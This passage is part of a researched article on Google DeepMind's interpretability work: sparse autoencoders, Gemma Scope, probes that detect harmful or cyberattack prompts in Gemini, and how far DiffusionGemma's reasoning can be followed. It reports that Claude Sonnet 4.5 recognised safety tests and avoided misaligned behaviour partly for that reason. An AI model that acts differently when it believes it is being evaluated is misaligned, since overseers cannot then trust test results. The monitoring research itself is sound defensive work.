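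The team scored the answers 2, 1 and 0, and Gated SAEs averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The test for a real advantage gave p = 0.06, so the team concluded only that the two designs were about equally interpretable. The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that all the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of SAEs. It also calls human interpretability a plausible proxy for usefulness, but the study did not measure usefulness itself.

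Kramár is the sixth of eight authors on the April paper. Its contribution statement credits Kramár for work on the rating study and for building most of the team's underlying interpretability software.

### JumpReLU SAEs

With shared weights, the two paths of a Gated SAE are equivalent to a single path with a threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from that simpler form. They replace ReLU with a function called JumpReLU:

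JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the encoder's value for a latent before this step, and θ is a positive threshold learned separately for each latent. Suppose z is about 2 when a concept is present and about 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference. ReLU keeps the 0.3, so the latent is weakly active almost everywhere. Subtracting 0.5 from every value before applying ReLU turns the 0.3 into zero but also lowers the 2 to 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 turns the 0.3 into zero and leaves the 2 unchanged.

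The July paper also replaces the L1 penalty with an *L0 penalty*, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent. In the shrinkage example, the loss becomes (1 − a)² + 0.4 for any positive a, so the best strength is now exactly 1. The latent stays on because the loss is 0.4 at that strength and would be 1 with the latent off. A concept of size 0.5 would be dropped, because leaving it out adds only 0.25 to the loss, less than the 0.4 penalty.

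Researchers had avoided this penalty because ordinary training can't use it. If we raise a threshold from 0.500 to 0.501, almost no token has a value in between, so on almost every token nothing changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero, and training never moves it. But the *average* loss over very many tokens does change smoothly, because a small share of tokens lies just above any threshold. Raising the threshold turns the latent off on those tokens, which saves λ each time and usually costs some accuracy. The slope of the average loss is

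(average extra error from turning the latent off − λ) × (density of tokens at the threshold)

If the extra error is smaller than λ, the threshold should rise. If it is larger, the threshold should fall.

The team estimates this slope with a *straight-through estimator*, an old technique that uses the real step when computing the output and a made-up slope when computing gradients. The made-up slope is zero except in a narrow window around the threshold, so only tokens inside the window contribute. If the window is too narrow, it contains few tokens and the estimates are noisy. If it is too wide, they are biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that averaging these slopes over a batch of tokens gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope. The penalty affects only the thresholds, so all the other weights are trained only for reconstruction.

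They compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, an existing design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every token. Each SAE had 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, using activations from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs, often slightly better. They also took less compute to train because they needed no auxiliary loss or sorting. The team called the result a "mild improvement". The published results cover only one model, although unpublished preliminary experiments on Pythia looked similar.

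Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable. The team also had Google's Gemini Flash write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict how strongly the latent would respond to each token. Average scores differed only slightly between designs. These scores are weak evidence of understanding because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations. An untrained SAE scored much worse than the trained ones, but still clearly above zero. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the more worrying result that such scores can fail to distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

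Kramár is the sixth of seven authors. According to the contribution statement, the code for training SAEs relied on an interpretability codebase that Kramár had largely written.

### Latents that are on too often

Some JumpReLU latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and they tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or under 80 of 131,000 latents, but they account for a much larger share of activations. If 70 latents are each active on at least 10% of tokens, they supply at least 7 of the active latents on an average token, and no SAE in that comparison had an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) above 100.

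Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the cause in a March 2025 post. Kramár is fifth of its eight authors, but Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Smith wrote this part. The average L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, so the penalty depends only on the total. A hundred latents that are each on 1% of the time give an L0 of 1, the same as one latent that is on 50.5% of the time and 99 that are each on 0.5% of the time. The penalty therefore doesn't specifically discourage a very frequent latent that helps reconstruction.

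Their remedy, the *quadratic-frequency penalty*, adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The penalty for a latent with frequency p is roughly p + p²/p₀, where p₀ sets the point at which the squared term becomes important. With p₀ at 10%, the total penalty is 1.1 for the hundred equal latents and about 3.6 for the uneven set. In tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same L0. Interpretability scores tended to improve once the team gave frequent latents more weight, although Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0.

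Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress, because the penalty might only split one obscure latent into several rarer but equally obscure ones, or remove something meaningful that nobody yet understood. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, supports the second worry. It found that most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never on together. SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different individual latents, but the latents covered the same subspace, which would be surprising if they were only accidents of training. They may describe a quantity that varies continuously and is nearly always present, which a dictionary of on-off concepts would represent badly.

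### Gemma Scope

SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and in 2024 most work on larger models covered only one layer, often of a model that outsiders could not inspect. On 31 July Google DeepMind released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of two others. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection. The two models covered in full have SAEs at three sites per layer: the attention output, the output of the neuron layer, and the residual stream.

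| Model | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 layers, three sites | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| | layers 5, 12 and 19, residual stream | 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 layers, three sites | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream | 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |

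One middle layer of each of the two smaller models also has SAEs in a series of sizes, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Counting versions with different L0, there are more than 2,000.

The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole project took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which DeepMind estimates is about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them was at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again for each SAE. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens of activations from a single site in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes.

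The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use and adapt the SAEs, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Neuronpedia has an interactive demonstration. Kramár, the seventh of ten authors, wrote Mishax, a Python library that let the team adapt its code to the newest Gemma models. DeepMind also released Mishax as open source.

In its own tests, the team also found weaknesses in the SAEs. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but part of the gain comes from *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several specialised latents in a larger one. A latent for legal language might split into one for contracts and one for court rulings. It is unclear which level of detail, if either, matches the model's own concepts. The SAEs also reconstructed worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because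 they had been trained mostly on English. But SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version, judged by the rise in loss.

Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs an immature technique and listed open problems that others could use the release to study, including whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts and whether they beat fair baselines on practical tasks. Outside researchers have since used both the SAEs and the method behind them. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) draws on this work to compare latents with neurons, and favours latents for analysing what a model knows.

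In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, using only medical text. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance in the activations than SAEs trained on broad data. They argue that a general SAE fills its limited dictionary with common patterns and misses specialised ones. If so, even a dictionary of a million latents is incomplete, and its contents depend on the training text as well as the model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say the quality of such open research encouraged them to make a second release, which adds a penalty on latents that activate very often.

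## Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025 the Google DeepMind team had SAEs that reconstructed activations fairly well and had many understandable latents, but it did not know whether they could do anything useful that a simpler tool could not. Smith and colleagues therefore chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, which can be scored without reference to interpretability. Smith and Rajamanoharan led the March 2025 post, which Kramár co-authored, and worked with Arthur Conmy to write the part on this experiment.

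### The harmful-intent experiment

The simplest detector is a *linear probe*. It gives an activation x the score w · x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. This probe is *dense* because it can use every number in the activation. The alternative is to run the activation through an SAE and train a classifier on one or a few of its latents. A *k-sparse* probe uses k latents.

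The team expected SAE probes to do better out of distribution (OOD), on data that differ in kind from the training data. A dense probe can learn any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents, such as ones for danger or violence, should be less able to.

The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The OOD prompts came from different datasets and included harmless requests that look toxic. The team also added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals, to some harmful prompts. It changed other harmful-looking prompts to make them harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. The OOD set used jailbreaks and harmless changes that the probes had not seen in training.

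The measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 OOD. The SAE methods did worse:

- The best single latent in the original Gemma Scope SAEs could not fit even the training data.
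- With about 20 latents, k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse OOD.
- Finetuning the SAEs on chat data improved the probes, but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.
- A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, instead of the real activation, lost 0.0018 on the ordinary test set and 0.048 OOD. With a finetuned SAE the OOD loss was 0.039.

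The original probe ranked about one pair in a thousand wrongly. The loss of 0.048 with the SAE's reconstruction would raise that to about one in twenty. The SAE had discarded information that the detector needed, but this had little measurable effect until the data changed.

Ordinary overfitting can't explain the gap, since the k-sparse probes did well on new prompts of the familiar kind. They must have relied more than the dense probe on patterns that hold only in the training datasets. Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons and suspect a mixture:

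- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would make a poor sparse probe.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Its dictionary may lack some of them altogether.
- It may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that using few latents gives no protection.

Better training could fix the second and third problems, but the first would be a limit of the whole approach. The loss from reconstruction is consistent with the second and third, though the experiment can't distinguish among the four. The team became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe at this task.

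SAEs helped find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This presumably improved the dense probe too, so the final scores slightly understate the SAEs' contribution.

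### More datasets, and the decision to step back

Results from one task are weak evidence about a general method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a much broader test from about the same time, using SAEs from Gemma Scope on 113 classification datasets. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improves results. For each dataset, the method that did best on validation data was scored on test data. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They also brought no average benefit when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets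 where the test data differed in distribution from the training data, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes.

A latent can be narrower than its description. A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

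They also examined an earlier, slightly positive result from Anthropic, which had used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt instead of its value on the last token. Taking the maximum raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the dense probes used only the last token. When the dense probes also combined information across tokens, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to make them change course. Parallel studies had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still thought SAEs promising for exploring mysterious failures in models, where nobody yet knows what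 to look for.

### Do the usual scores show that an SAE has learned anything?

The 2025 studies compared SAEs with other tools, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with partly random versions.

They began with artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts seem to in real models. All four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but JumpReLU and the other two designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

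On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values throughout. In the mildest version, each latent's direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

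Directions kept "near random" can still move substantially during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance of a JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores also dropped clearly for another design. Only the probing scores stayed about the same. The experiment is strong evidence against using probing accuracy as a sign of meaningful latents, and weaker evidence that training achieves little. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

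The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can reveal what nobody thought to label. A linear probe needs examples of a known property, while an SAE produces a list of patterns to inspect. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that often disagreed with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, plausibly because a one-latent classifier has little capacity to learn the wrong labels.

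The sentences that logistic regression flagged also pointed to the labelling errors, so even here the SAE was not essential. Its advantage is partly convenience. Ready-made SAEs come with searchable descriptions, and one SAE can separate several patterns that a single probe would mix together. Smith and colleagues add that an SAE for a small open model can expose problems in data meant for a larger one. They also think SAEs could help audit models for hidden problems, but their own success was in auditing data.

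### The case for neurons

Researchers now also dispute the premise that SAEs are necessary because single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In early 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further that autumn.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. This second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with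 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions of strong activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most such a test could restore.

In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, because neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures had mostly started with one idea and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. A preliminary audit of another Qwen model suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative extremes separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

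Telling relevant passages from random text is a fairly easy test, and the descriptions work best for strong activations. The simulation result is more impressive because it measures the effect on the model. If it holds up for other models, there is much less reason to train a separate dictionary, and methods that rank neurons, such as attribution patching, become more useful. It would not show that neurons are better detectors than probes.

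### A pragmatic programme and a second Gemma Scope

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the Google DeepMind team's wider change of direction. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It recommended giving each project a *proxy task*, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only after those fail.

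In the main example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers repaired the evaluation without needing a full account of the network. They found a direction in its activations linked to recognising tests and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

The team also criticised its own work on SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without knowing what a better score would make possible. In hindsight, it thought proxy tasks would have taught it more in less time. It still considered SAEs useful for discovery.

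One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by asking in advance what they would be good for, and that choosing projects this way steers people away from deep questions. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The SAE results support the team's narrower point about measurement, since better reconstruction had not brought better detection, but they can't settle how much basic research a field should do.

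The same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides SAEs, which reconstruct a single activation, it includes *transcoders*, which imitate the computation of a layer of neurons. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but still hopes they will be useful to the community. Google DeepMind (2025) suggests using them to debug unexpected behaviour and to audit AI agents.

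### Probes for Gemini

The March 2025 post had predicted that linear probes could monitor models using little compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe what was needed to make probes work for Google's main language model. Kramár and Conmy contributed equally. Kramár was the first to find that probes based on a maximum could handle long prompts, and built much of the infrastructure.

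The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second language model might double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. But simple probes average their scores over every token, which is a problem because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

Suppose a harmful request contains ten suspicious tokens that score 10 each, every other token in the prompt scores −1, and a probe flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 90)/100 = 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is about −0.9999, close to the −1 it would be without the request.

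The probe the team selected computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights that favour the more informative tokens. The prompt's score is the highest of these averages. In the example, the window containing the ten suspicious tokens scores 10 however long the rest of the prompt is.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because a million tokens provide a million chances for a harmless passage to score too high. The results show both problems:

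| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, maximum over short windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
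| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure the selected probe was slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and better than the smaller Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. The probe was weak on conversations that become malicious over several turns, missing 26.25% of attacks compared with 13.51% for Flash.

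Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on shorter prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a similar overall error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to test about 2,500 probe designs. It independently produced similar maximum-based designs, and its best design had an error of 2.53%. The differences among the top probes were not statistically significant.

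Combining the probe with Flash worked better still. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain prompts to Flash. The combined system had a lower error than Flash alone while sending it fewer than one prompt in ten, and one version did this at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

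These findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. Adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts to the defence, remain an unsolved problem.

The Gemini results also qualify those of March 2025, because they show that success on one kind of OOD data is little evidence of success on another. A dense linear probe that was almost perfect on new datasets and new jailbreaks missed nearly every attack in very long prompts. The fix changed how the probe combined the same activations and did not require an SAE.

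### Can people still follow a diffusion model's reasoning?

Monitoring also depends on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Most language models write one token at a time and never revise it. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over many steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position, and people can't read the vectors directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked whether this design hides more of the model's reasoning. Kramár is fourth of fourteen authors but not one of the three primary contributors.

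They first measured *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation with no point that people can interpret. DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes token by token, if the vectors between steps count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

To find out which figure applies, the team replaced each vector with one built only from the model's most probable tokens at that position. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% did not reduce scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. The vectors therefore mostly contain readable guesses about the answer, which supports the lower figure.

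The team then tested whether a monitor could infer facts about both models' reasoning from their outputs, such as whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. The two models were about equally easy to monitor. One reason may be that DiffusionGemma writes long answers as several blocks in order, like an ordinary model.

Readable steps do not always reveal how the model reached its answer. When DiffusionGemma was asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining, it first favoured 9, worked out the explanation further down, and then changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text lacked a necessary step.

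Google DeepMind's *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* concludes that the model is not significantly less transparent overall, although its methods of reasoning remain harder to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on the model's design and training and may not hold for later models. A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, also found the model highly monitorable. In rare cases, keeping only the most likely token would have harmed the computation, but even then the vector held an interpretable mixture of alternatives.
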